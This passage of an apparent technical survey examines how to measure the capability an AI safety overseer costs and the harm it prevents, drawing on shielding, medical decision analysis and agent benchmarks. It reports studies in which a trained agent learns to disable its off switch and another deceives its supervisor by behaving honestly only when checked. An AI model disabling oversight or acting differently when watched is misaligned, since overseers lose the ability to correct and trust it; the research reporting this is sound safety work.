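The shield that minimised cost made 52% more overrides than the one that minimised overrides, but its cost was 9% lower. A likely explanation is that slowing down opens a gap, which has a cost but makes further overrides less likely, while staying at the same speed keeps the car close and soon requires another override. Permissiveness could not have predicted the difference either, because all these shields allow the same actions.

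Choosing replacement actions by the agent's ratings worked no better than choosing them at random. The ratings are *Q* values learned without the shield, so, as with the robot at the two doors, they are calculated as if no further overrides will occur. The published comparison has no error margins, so the 1.1% difference may be noise.

Training under the shield lowered the cost by 4,459, compared with 603 for the best choice of replacement. This is only one simulated problem, but the gap is large enough that a designer who can retrain the agent should probably do that before refining the replacements.

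### Agents that learned with the overseer

A robot's quickest route takes 5 minutes but goes through a laboratory it is not allowed to enter. The permitted route takes 8 minutes. An agent that learned without the overseer walks 3 minutes to the laboratory, is stopped at the door, walks back and starts again. An agent that learned with the overseer takes the permitted route from the start.

| Training | Overseer present on the day | Overrides | Minutes |
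|---|---|---|---|
| Without overseer | No | 0 | 5 |
| Without overseer | Yes | 1 | 14 |
| With overseer | Yes | 0 | 8 |

The first agent loses 9 minutes to the overseer. The rule makes 3 of them unavoidable. The other 6 come from a plan that did not allow for being stopped, and training can recover them. The retrained agent's log contains no overrides, although the overseer still makes its route 3 minutes longer than the unrestricted one. The formula for splitting the loss among overrides doesn't cover this case, because it compares the same agent with and without the overseer, and training has changed the agent.

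Whether an agent trained with an overseer learns to allow for overrides depends on the learning algorithm, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value by adding its reward to the discounted value of the best action afterwards. If the training data record the executed actions rather than those the agent chose, these estimates reflect what each action does when it takes place, and they are calculated as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning then settles on the policy that would be best with no overseer, provided that every action still takes place often enough in every state. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, do take overrides into account.

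Learning to expect overrides is not always an advantage, because an agent may also learn to prevent them, and this would appear as an improvement in task loss. In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. The agent trained with an evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, but the one trained with Q-learning did not.

Q-learning can also learn to account for many kinds of override if the data contain the proposed action instead of the executed one. The algorithm then treats the override as part of the environment's response.

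### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) base a theorem on this arrangement in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Here, an action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the winning region, the states from which the agent can always avoid failure. A perfect filter φ, like the most permissive shield, passes every safe action unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one.

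If the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, the action φ(*s*, *a*) takes place. The best value that the agent can achieve through the filter satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all proposals *a* of E[*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

The agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it, and no other action takes place. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. This equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

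Suppose an agent can choose among five speeds and the top two are unsafe. One shield replaces both with speed 3, and another replaces both with speed 1. Under either shield, the agent can still use speeds 1, 2 and 3 by proposing them, so once it has learned to propose the best safe speed, the choice of replacement doesn't reduce its performance. The replacement mattered in the cruise-control experiment because the agent had not learned with the shield.

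The theorem has several conditions:

- Every training episode starts in the winning region.
- Rewards are bounded, and the environment, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time.
- The filter lets no unsafe action through and blocks no safe one.
- The learning algorithm converges, which usually requires it to explore enough.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

The last condition matters because the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals. If the filter changes speeds 4 and 5 to 3, and 3 is the best safe choice, the agent may settle on proposing 5. If someone then removes the filter, the agent will travel at speed 5.

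Oh and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower long-run performance, but their baseline is the best safe policy, not an agent that is free to break the rule. In the laboratory example, the theorem guarantees that the robot will learn to take 8 minutes instead of 14, but not that it will get down to 5. If the filter is too cautious and also blocks speed 3, the agent can never do better than speed 2, however long it trains. This makes the theorem a good argument for permissive overseers, although few real filters are perfect. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) is more ambitious and aims to restrict a learner's behaviour without changing what it identifies as the optimum. Its supervisor can disable any action, and the learner always complies.

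Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car that had to avoid touching walls while either reaching a goal among pillars or driving fast round a circle. Their stricter filter simulates what would happen if a fallback controller took over after each proposed action, and allows the action only if the car would reach a safe stop. Agents trained with this filter had no violations in five training runs on either task. Agents trained with a second filter, which relies on a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations but fewer than unfiltered agents had. On the goal task, agents trained with either filter earned about as much return as agents trained without one. On the circle task, agents trained with the stricter filter learned faster and earned a clearly higher return.

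These results show that a filter can have zero or negative task loss, but the tasks were favourable to the filter. Touching a wall or pillar ended the episode for the standard unfiltered agent, so breaking the rule rarely increased its reward, and the circle lay entirely inside the walls. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which the best unsafe policy gets much more reward than the best safe one.

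### Why learning can stall

The theorem is about where learning ends and doesn't cover how quickly the agent gets there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, and identified a problem they call action aliasing. Suppose the filter limits a motor's power to 2, and the best setting is 1. Proposals of 3, 5 and 9 all become 2 and earn the same reward. An agent that proposes 5 can't tell from the reward that 4 is closer to the best setting, so it may never reach 1.

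The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Proposing 4 then scores better than proposing 5, which rewards the agent for moving towards the safe range. Deviation is useful as a training signal here, even though it may be a poor measure of lost performance.

Markgraf and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks with an algorithm that chooses its actions at random around a preferred value. The penalty improved performance greatly when the agent had to balance a pendulum or a quadrotor, where the safest state is also the goal. It helped slightly in managing a building's energy use. It made performance slightly worse in a navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles. One likely reason is that the agent's random actions sometimes take it over the boundary, so it learns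 from the penalty to stay further from the obstacles than it needs to. On the pendulum task, larger penalties could make performance much worse.

Markgraf and colleagues also compared two ways of training with the filter. One treats it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and the other builds it into the policy so that the learning algorithm can calculate how each proposal affects the executed action. They prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. In practice, with an algorithm that used a deterministic policy, several training runs of the second version failed to converge unless they added a correction for aliasing. Two agents trained under the same filter can therefore have very different task losses, even though the same optimum is available to both.

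### What the measure needs

Measuring task loss requires a reward function, which nobody has written down for many jobs, and an estimate of what would have happened without the overseer. No company would send out a test car without its safety driver to measure how much the driver slows it down. A simulator can provide the estimate if it is accurate in the dangerous situations that the overseer normally prevents, but engineers often have the least data on those situations.

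Small losses are also hard to detect. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks without the overseer and 88% with it, an experimenter needs about 3,800 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A log of overrides shows much sooner that something has changed, though it doesn't measure the effect on task completion.

### Credit for unsafe shortcuts

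A more serious objection is that task loss counts everything the agent gained without the overseer as worth keeping. In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the agents that performed best on the task were unshielded ones trained with little or no penalty for safety violations. These agents did commit violations, but the performance figures left them out. A shield that prevents crashes has a positive task loss when compared with such an agent, even if the agent performed better only by driving dangerously.

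In a small experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but 10% of the time it gets the other. In the real task, it earns 2 for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it earns 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives −3. Without the supervisor, the best policy exploits the flaw everywhere and earns 2.8 on average. The rewards imply the following losses compared with that policy.

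| Agent | Behaviour | Expected return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Q-learning | Chooses the real task and tries to exploit both | −2.6 | 5.4 |
| Honest agent, for comparison | Chooses the real task and exploits neither | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Trained by an evolution strategy | Chooses the real task, is honest in simulation and exploits the real one | 2.7 | 0.1 |

By this measure, the honest agent loses ten times as much task performance to supervision as the agent that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say the agent trained by Q-learning is arguably preferable to the deceptive one, despite its low return, because its repeated failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

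One repair is to include harm in the reward, so that shortcuts no longer raise the agent's score. This combines lost capability and prevented harm in a single number, so an overseer that ruins much of the agent's work can score the same as one that does almost nothing. Another is to count only tasks that the agent completes safely. A third is to compare against the best safe policy instead of the unsupervised agent, as Oh and colleagues do. That removes the credit for shortcuts, but it also leaves out any performance lost to the rule itself, such as the extra 3 minutes needed to go around the laboratory. Those minutes are a real loss if the rule forbids something harmless.

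## Estimating harm that an override prevented

To judge whether an overseer is worthwhile, we also need to know how much harm it prevents. This is hard to measure because a successful override prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. If an overseer stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether anyone would have needed the files.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have appeared in court. The harms an overseer misses therefore tend to come to light, because the action takes place, while a false block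 often looks the same as a correct one. Engineers who adjust an overseer after each visible mistake will tend to make it stricter.

Prevented harm is the difference between two expected outcomes for the same agent and the same tasks:

prevented harm = expected harm without the overseer − expected harm with it.

It is negative if overrides do more harm than they prevent, for instance by making a car brake suddenly in front of a lorry.

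### Why counting correct blocks overstates the benefit

Reviewers usually call a block correct if the action broke a rule or looked harmful, which is easier to judge than whether it would have done damage. Suppose an overseer blocks 100 attempts to delete important files. Forty would have failed anyway because the agent lacked permission. Another safeguard would have caught 30 of the remaining 60, and users could have restored the files from a backup in 20 of the last 30. The 100 correct blocks therefore prevented 10 permanent losses. If the agent later found another way to delete two of those 10 files, the overseer prevented only eight.

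The gap can be large in real tests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five language models on simulated customer service tasks with an overseer that checked every tool call against formal rules. Over two rounds, one with bare refusals and one with explanations, the overseer stopped 1,702 calls, or about 850 per round. In a round without the overseer, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect. Of the stopped calls, 551 would probably have failed anyway because they were invalid, mostly because agents tried to use the customer's tools. Another 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the agents' policy. A blocked agent may also retry, which increases the number of blocks but not the harm prevented.

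Counting blocks can also underestimate the harm prevented. One block may prevent a series of accidents, and a preemptive shield can prevent harm without producing any blocks to count.

### What to compare an action with

Two groups have proposed formal definitions of harm, and they disagree about the right comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If *U* is how good the outcome is for the person affected, the expected harm is

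E[max(0, *U*(outcome of the default) − *U*(actual outcome))].

Benefit is the same expression as harm with the two outcomes swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, but the definition keeps them separate, so saving one patient does not cancel out killing another.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and kills none, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10% who would have lived, so its expected harm is 10%.

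The same distinction applies to overseers if we take the agent's proposed action as the default. One overseer might prevent 30 accidents and cause none, while another prevents 40 and causes 10. Both reduce accidents by 30 overall, but many people would prefer the first. Richens and colleagues allow for this by giving harm an extra weight, which they call harm aversion.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action does harm if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative could have led to a better outcome. They may hold some other facts fixed when deciding what caused the outcome. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply this definition to the two treatments and take a cure as the default. Treatment 2 now harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have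 killed later. Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2.

Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for a particular question. We can make the standard treatment the default when we ask about a doctor who neglects a duty to treat. They also argue that a drug that fails to save someone is less effective than the alternative, not harmful.

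In Richens and colleagues' main counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. Richens and colleagues find this wrong because the soldier would have died either way.

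Overlapping safeguards raise the same difficulty. Suppose a filter blocks a deletion that a permission check would also have stopped. Without the filter, the files would still be safe, so the filter prevented nothing. But if we hold fixed that the permission check never had to act, the filter saved the files. The first answer is more useful for deciding whether to remove the filter. However, the same reasoning would also justify removing the permission check, and removing both would lose the files. An operator therefore needs to estimate the effect of removing safeguards together as well as one at a time.

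Some statisticians object to basing decisions on counterfactual definitions. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call a related approach by Judea Pearl and colleagues "dangerously misguided". Suppose a treatment saves 30 patients in 100 and kills 20 who would have lived. A rule that gives harm twice the weight of benefit would reject the treatment, and 10 more patients in every 100 would die. A trial also cannot show how many of the patients who died would otherwise have lived, because nobody is both treated and untreated.

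Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that pairwise comparisons can form a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on none than on weak ones. Average outcomes cannot form such a circle, and a randomised trial can estimate them. This favours defining prevented harm as a difference between average outcomes and separately recording any harm that overrides cause.

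### Labelled test cases

One way to fill in the missing outcome is to test the overseer on actions already labelled harmful or harmless. *AgentBoundary* (2026) provides 2,787 groups of related tasks that agents can carry out, with labels that people have checked. Such tests measure how many harmful actions an overseer catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, without putting anyone at risk.

Tests with hazards included measure what share of them an overseer catches, but not how often agents attempt harmful actions in normal use or how much damage each would do. If an agent attempts 10 harmful deletions a month, the overseer catches 90%, and each deletion would waste four hours of work, the overseer prevents 36 hours of lost work a month. The test provides only the 90% figure, and that figure doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to include.

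The labels may be wrong. Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether agents had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of tasks without the overseer and 5.6% or 6.5% with it, depending on whether the overseer explained its refusals. This suggests that the overseer prevented violations in three or four tasks out of 100. But the judge was one of the five models in the test, so it graded some of its own work, and it could overlook evidence the overseer checked.

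Labels for single actions also leave out what the agent does after a block. *OSGuard* (2026) therefore tests the same overseer on single actions and during whole tasks, where a blocked agent receives feedback and can try again a limited number of times.

### Replaying the same proposal

In a simulator, engineers can carry out the action the overseer blocked and see what happens. Zheng and colleagues did this for agents that write to a shared database. They saved 3,456 proposals from three language models and replayed each one under different guards and with no guard. They counted a block as needless if the write would have completed safely without the guard.

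A separate program decided whether a write was safe by comparing the record as it stood just before the write with a list of requirements. For example, an agent could promote a data snapshot only if the snapshot had passed validation and nobody had already promoted it. The program also looked for duplicate effects. No language model had to judge the outcome, although the researchers developed the guards and the checking program for the same set of tasks.

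The researchers also ran 3,520 scripted writes under each guard. In 1,600 of these, someone else's change made the write unsafe, and in another 1,600 the change was harmless. All three main guards stopped every unsafe write. Zheng and colleagues use "precision" to mean that a guard lets through no unsafe writes and blocks no harmless ones. Their counts can also be used to calculate precision in the usual sense, which is the share of blocks that stopped something harmful.

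| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 change in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% | 56% | 1.2% |
| The conditions for a safe write no longer hold | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column applies the same error rates to a different mix of changes. The test used an even mix by design, so its precision figures are weak evidence of how many blocks would be needless in normal use.

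The timing of the changes matters just as much. Zheng and colleagues also tested a simpler check that reads the record and then writes to it in a separate step. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, compared with at most 0.2% when changes arrived at random times. Replacing this check with one of the three guards would therefore prevent much harm in the forced test and almost none in the random one.

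Replaying a single proposal also doesn't show what the agent does after the block. In a separate experiment, agents tried the unsafe write again after 48.2% of blocks when the guard returned only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy. When it returned the condition that had failed and the current value, they tried again after 1.6%. An operator who counted every repeated block as prevented harm would credit more prevented harm to the guard with the less helpful message.

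Replay assumes that the simulator reproduces the consequences of the blocked action. This assumption is reasonable for a database that engineers can copy, but much harder to meet for traffic. Companies testing self-driving cars in California faced the same problem when they had to decide whether a driver's takeover had been necessary. Replay is close to useless if the harm depends on how people would have reacted.

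### Logging verdicts without enforcing them

An overseer can also record which actions it would have blocked and let them all go ahead. Sankar and colleagues found their 33 forbidden calls this way, by checking the logs of unsupervised agents afterwards. The method reveals false blocks as well as missed harms, because every action has a real outcome. It works only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to the action that caused it.

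Logging alone cannot show how an agent would respond to being blocked, so researchers have to compare runs with and without enforcement. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents without an overseer made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of 1,600 test runs. With an overseer that checked only the agents' text, the unsafe rate on financial tasks rose from 4.5% to 6.5%, though the increase may be due to chance.

Such comparisons need to measure harm directly. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested an overseer that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. Task rewards improved in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, but the researchers note that reward "is not a direct measure of prevented harm".

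Logging an overseer's verdicts without enforcing them is reasonable in a test environment, or where users can easily undo mistakes. It is unethical if a flagged action could seriously injure someone, because the operator would be recording a warning and ignoring it. A safer option is to keep enforcing an existing overseer's verdicts and log those of its proposed replacement without enforcing them. Outcomes are then missing only for actions the existing overseer blocks.

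### Withholding some overrides at random

The payments company Stripe uses a model to block card payments that are likely to be fraudulent. It lets a small random share of these payments through to find out what would have happened without the block. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who worked on the system, explains the method with invented numbers.

Suppose the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. Stripe releases 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is therefore about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point, and about 80,000 of the 100,000 payments were fraudulent. If the model passed another 10,000 frauds, its recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. Stripe stopped only about 76,000 frauds, because it released the other 4,000.

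The company can reduce the cost by releasing fewer of the payments that look most suspicious. Manapat describes this as spending a budget for deliberate fraud where the model is least certain. The company then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance stands for five similar payments, and one with a 1% chance stands for 100. The estimates become less precise as the company releases fewer payments.

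Releasing a random sample of blocked actions gives an unbiased estimate of how many blocked actions were harmful, as long as the outcomes of the released ones eventually become known. For card fraud, this can take two months. The estimate doesn't show whether blocked criminals try another card, so stopping 76,000 payments may prevent fewer than 76,000 frauds.

The method suits small losses that the operator can repay. An operator should not release an action that might kill someone or destroy data permanently. But if it releases only low-stakes actions, the results apply only to low-stakes blocks, and high-stakes blocks may be right more or less often.

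Differences between reviewers can sometimes replace deliberate releases. If cases reach reviewers roughly at random, a lenient reviewer will pass some actions that a strict one would have blocked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods that use these differences. The differences provide no direct evidence about actions that every reviewer would block. Reviewers may also act on information missing from the logs. In that case, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may only narrow the estimate to a range.

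### When no harm has happened yet

All these methods struggle with rare harm. Suppose each action independently does harm with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. The approximation is good even for small tests. For 20 trials without a failure, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an exact bound of 13.9%, while 3/*n* gives 15%.

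| Actions with no harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful actions per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million actions without harm. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 1,000 actions will find no harm 99.9% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes this agent from a perfectly safe one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative.

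Trials are often not independent. If 100,000 actions come from 100 long sessions, and one misunderstanding can affect a whole session, it is safer to set *n* to 100 and conclude that up to 3% of sessions may involve harm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI developers' safety reports, some of which count tasks that a model attempted up to 30 times each. If a report gives neither the number of trials nor its rounding rule, a reported rate of 0% may have been rounded down from a small positive rate.

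A clean record with the overseer on also bounds only the harm that remains with it on, so estimating the harm it prevented requires evidence about the blocked actions. Suppose an overseer would block 1,000 actions, and the operator releases 50 of them at random without any harm. The upper bound on the harm rate is then about 6%, so between zero and about 60 of the 1,000 actions could be harmful. This bound may be low enough to justify relaxing the overseer if the worst outcome is an hour of lost work. But if the worst outcome is losing a hospital's records, even one harmful action in 1,000 could justify all the blocks, and the operator should not have released any of the actions.

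Engineers can instead estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. Suppose an agent could destroy a company's data only by obtaining a password, disabling the backups and deleting the database. If each step has a 1% chance, the whole sequence has a chance of one in a million. A few thousand trials in a test environment could measure the chance of each step. But multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, and an agent that has already disabled the backups is probably much more likely to delete the database. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a task of several steps, but cautions that these bounds depend on assumptions that safety audits do not test.

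## Weighing lost capability against prevented harm

Once a company has estimated how much work an overseer wastes and how much harm it prevents, it needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm, and assume for now that all ten harms are equally bad. Overseer A makes 100 overrides that waste 2 minutes each, and stops 9 of the harms. Overseer B makes 5 overrides that waste 12 minutes each, and stops 4.

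| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 0.5% | B |
| Precision | 9% | 80% | B |
| Harmless actions blocked | 9.2% | 0.1% | B |
| Time lost | 200 minutes | 60 minutes | B |
| Harms missed | 1 | 6 | A |

B looks much better than A on override rate and precision, but those measures leave out the six harms B misses. A stops 5 more harms than B and loses 140 more minutes, or 28 minutes per additional harm. A is therefore better if preventing a harm is worth losing more than 28 minutes, and B is better if it is worth losing between 15 and 28. If it is worth less than 15 minutes, the company should use neither, because B loses 60 minutes to stop 4 harms.

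### Safety first, cost second

One rule, called a lexicographic order, ranks overseers by the harm they let through and uses lost capability only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This avoids having to decide how much lost capability a given harm is worth. A ranks first under this rule, however much capability its overrides lose.

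Ranking harm ahead of lost capability has the advantage that no number of small savings can justify an extra harm. Anyone who chooses the least intrusive shield from among the sound ones is already following this order. The ranking also simplifies the computation. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) studies games in which a player has to reach a target while keeping several costs low, such as a vehicle's delay and energy use. If the player ranks the costs in advance, there is a single best result, and an algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

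The rule accepts any loss of capability in exchange for any gain in safety. An overseer that blocked all 1,000 actions, losing 2 minutes on each, would stop the tenth harm, so the rule would rank it above A. But it would lose another 1,800 minutes and prevent the agent from doing anything. The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain, because almost every action has some tiny probability of ending badly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state with any probability above zero, which may rule out most actions.

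### Putting a price on harm

A weighted sum converts harm into the same unit as the lost work. If each missed harm counts as *h* minutes of lost work, the total is 200 + *h* minutes for A and 60 + 6*h* minutes for B. The totals are equal when *h* is 28.

The best argument for using a single exchange rate between time and harm is consistency. Suppose a company spends 100 minutes to prevent one harm but refuses to spend 10 to prevent another that is just as bad. It could have prevented the second instead of the first and saved 90 minutes. Using the same rate for every decision rules this out.

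The price also determines when to block an individual action. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *c* the cost of a false block and *h* the cost of a missed harm. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and passing has an expected cost of *ph*. Blocking is better if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If blocking a harmless action wastes 2 minutes and allowing a harmful one wastes 98, the overseer should block any action with more than a 2% chance of harm. About 49 in 50 of the actions just above this threshold are harmless, but blocking them still saves time on average. Low precision is therefore poor evidence that an overseer is too strict.

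The formula counts no loss for a correct block. In the two-overseer example, correct blocks also take time, so *h* should be the time lost to the harm minus the time taken by the block that would have prevented it. If a harm would waste 100 minutes and the block takes 2, *h* is 98.

### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat someone who may have a disease. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold, with the loss from treating a healthy person in place of *c* and the benefit from treating a sick one in place of *h*.

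Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a method on this threshold in 2006. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, it scores a diagnostic test by its net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*.

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. The weight *w* is the odds at the threshold, *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals *c*/*h*. For an overseer, net benefit is harms stopped per action minus false blocks per action, with the false blocks multiplied by *w* to express them in units of harm. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

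The table gives the net benefit of the two overseers per 1,000 actions. Blocking nothing always scores zero.

| Threshold | One missed harm is as bad as | A | B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 false blocks | 8.91 | 4.00 | 9.01 |
| 1% | 99 false blocks | 8.08 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 19 false blocks | 4.21 | 3.95 | −42.1 |
| 10% | 9 false blocks | −1.11 | 3.89 | −100.0 |

A is better than B at thresholds up to about 5.3%, where a missed harm is as bad as 18 false blocks. This assumes that a false block is equally bad under both overseers, but B's overrides take six times as long as A's. If they also took 2 minutes, B would lose only 10 minutes in total, and A would be better only if a missed harm were as bad as losing more than 38 minutes, instead of 28.

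The usual objection is that nobody knows how many false blocks one harm is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that profit and loss are unknown in most medical applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that their ratio varies between clinicians and between patients. A decision curve partly avoids this problem. A company that is sure a harm is worse than 50 false blocks can choose A without deciding whether the number is 60 or 600.

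The probabilities also have to be right. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer, one of which ranked patients by risk better but was miscalibrated, so its stated risks did not match how often cancer occurred. An overseer with this fault could rank every action correctly and still block far too many. If it assigns a 5% risk to actions that do harm 1% of the time, a 2% threshold will block all of them, although the company should let them through.

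### Caps and the prices they imply

A company can instead limit one quantity and minimise the other. Only A qualifies if the company accepts at most 2 missed harms per 1,000 actions, and only B qualifies if it accepts false blocks on at most 1% of harmless actions. Limits are easy to state and audit. A regulator can cap harm without knowing what a company's time is worth, and a manager can cap false blocks low enough that users don't switch the overseer off.

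Every cap that affects the choice between A and B still implies an exchange rate between minutes and harms. Suppose the company uses A for a share *q* of its batches of 1,000 actions and B for the rest. On average it misses *q* + 6(1 − *q*) harms per batch and loses 200*q* + 60(1 − *q*) minutes. To miss no more than 3 harms, it needs *q* = 0.6 and loses 144 minutes. To miss no more than 2, it needs *q* = 0.8 and loses 172. Lowering the cap by one harm therefore loses another 28 minutes per batch, and A and B have equal weighted sums when each missed harm counts as 28 minutes.

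In optimisation, this price is the constraint's multiplier. To minimise lost time *T* while keeping harm *H* at or below a limit *m*, one can minimise

*T* + λ(*H* − *m*),

where the multiplier λ is the rate at which the lowest achievable *T* rises as *m* falls. If the company would have met the limit anyway, λ is zero. In the example, λ depends on where the limit is.

| Limit on missed harms | Cheapest way to meet it | Price of preventing one more |
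|---|---|---|
| Between 6 and 10 | Mix B with no overseer | 15 minutes |
| Between 1 and 6 | Mix A with B | 28 minutes |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mix A with blocking everything | 1,800 minutes |

Lowering the limit from one harm to zero sacrifices 64 times as much capability as lowering it from two to one, even though a limit of zero sounds only slightly stricter than a limit of one. Anyone who sets a limit should calculate this ratio and ask whether they would knowingly accept it.

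### Publishing the frontier

The remaining option is to report harm and lost capability separately and let others choose. An overseer is on the Pareto frontier if no other overseer does at least as well on both and better on one. A and B are both on the frontier, so a hospital and a games studio can reasonably pick different overseers from the same two results.

A frontier can also include overseers that would not be chosen at any exchange rate between missed harms and lost minutes. Suppose overseer C misses 4 harms and loses 150 minutes. Neither A nor B beats it on both counts. But if each missed harm counts as 28 minutes, A and B each total 228 minutes and C totals 262. At any other rate, either A or B still has a lower total than C. However, C is the right choice if the company allows at most 4 missed harms and cannot mix overseers.

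A frontier is harder to compute than a ranked result. Brihaye and Goeminne's algorithm takes exponential time to find one, and the player may have to remember how much of each limit it has already used. Someone also still has to choose a point on the frontier.

### A weighted sum at the traffic lights

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses a weighted sum of two penalties to decide when a shield should override a traffic-light controller. The first is the difference, at each step, between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue. The second is a fixed penalty each time the shield changes the controller's command. With equal weights, an override penalty of 5 equals an imbalance of five cars for one step. The shield minimises the long-run average of this sum.

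In a simulation of one crossing, the controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green. After 500 seconds, the share of cars on one road rose to 65%, and queues built up. Pranger and colleagues tested three shields, with override costs of 5, 7 and 9. All three cut waiting times by orders of magnitude, although those with higher costs took longer to start intervening. By the end, all three had the same waiting times and override rates.

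Both the override cost and the shield's model delayed intervention. At first, the model counted at most three waiting cars on each road, so it treated long queues as short ones and overrides seemed not to be worth their cost. The shields intervened more once regular updates allowed the model to represent longer queues. Underestimating harm therefore has much the same effect as setting the override cost too high, and an engineer who sees too few overrides should check both.

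### A threshold on relative risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, object to weights. They consider it undesirable to settle the trade-off between safety and performance by attaching weights, and compare this to tinkering with an agent's rewards. Their shield has a threshold instead. For each available action, it calculates the lowest probability of an accident that the agent could still achieve afterwards. It then allows an action if

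δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

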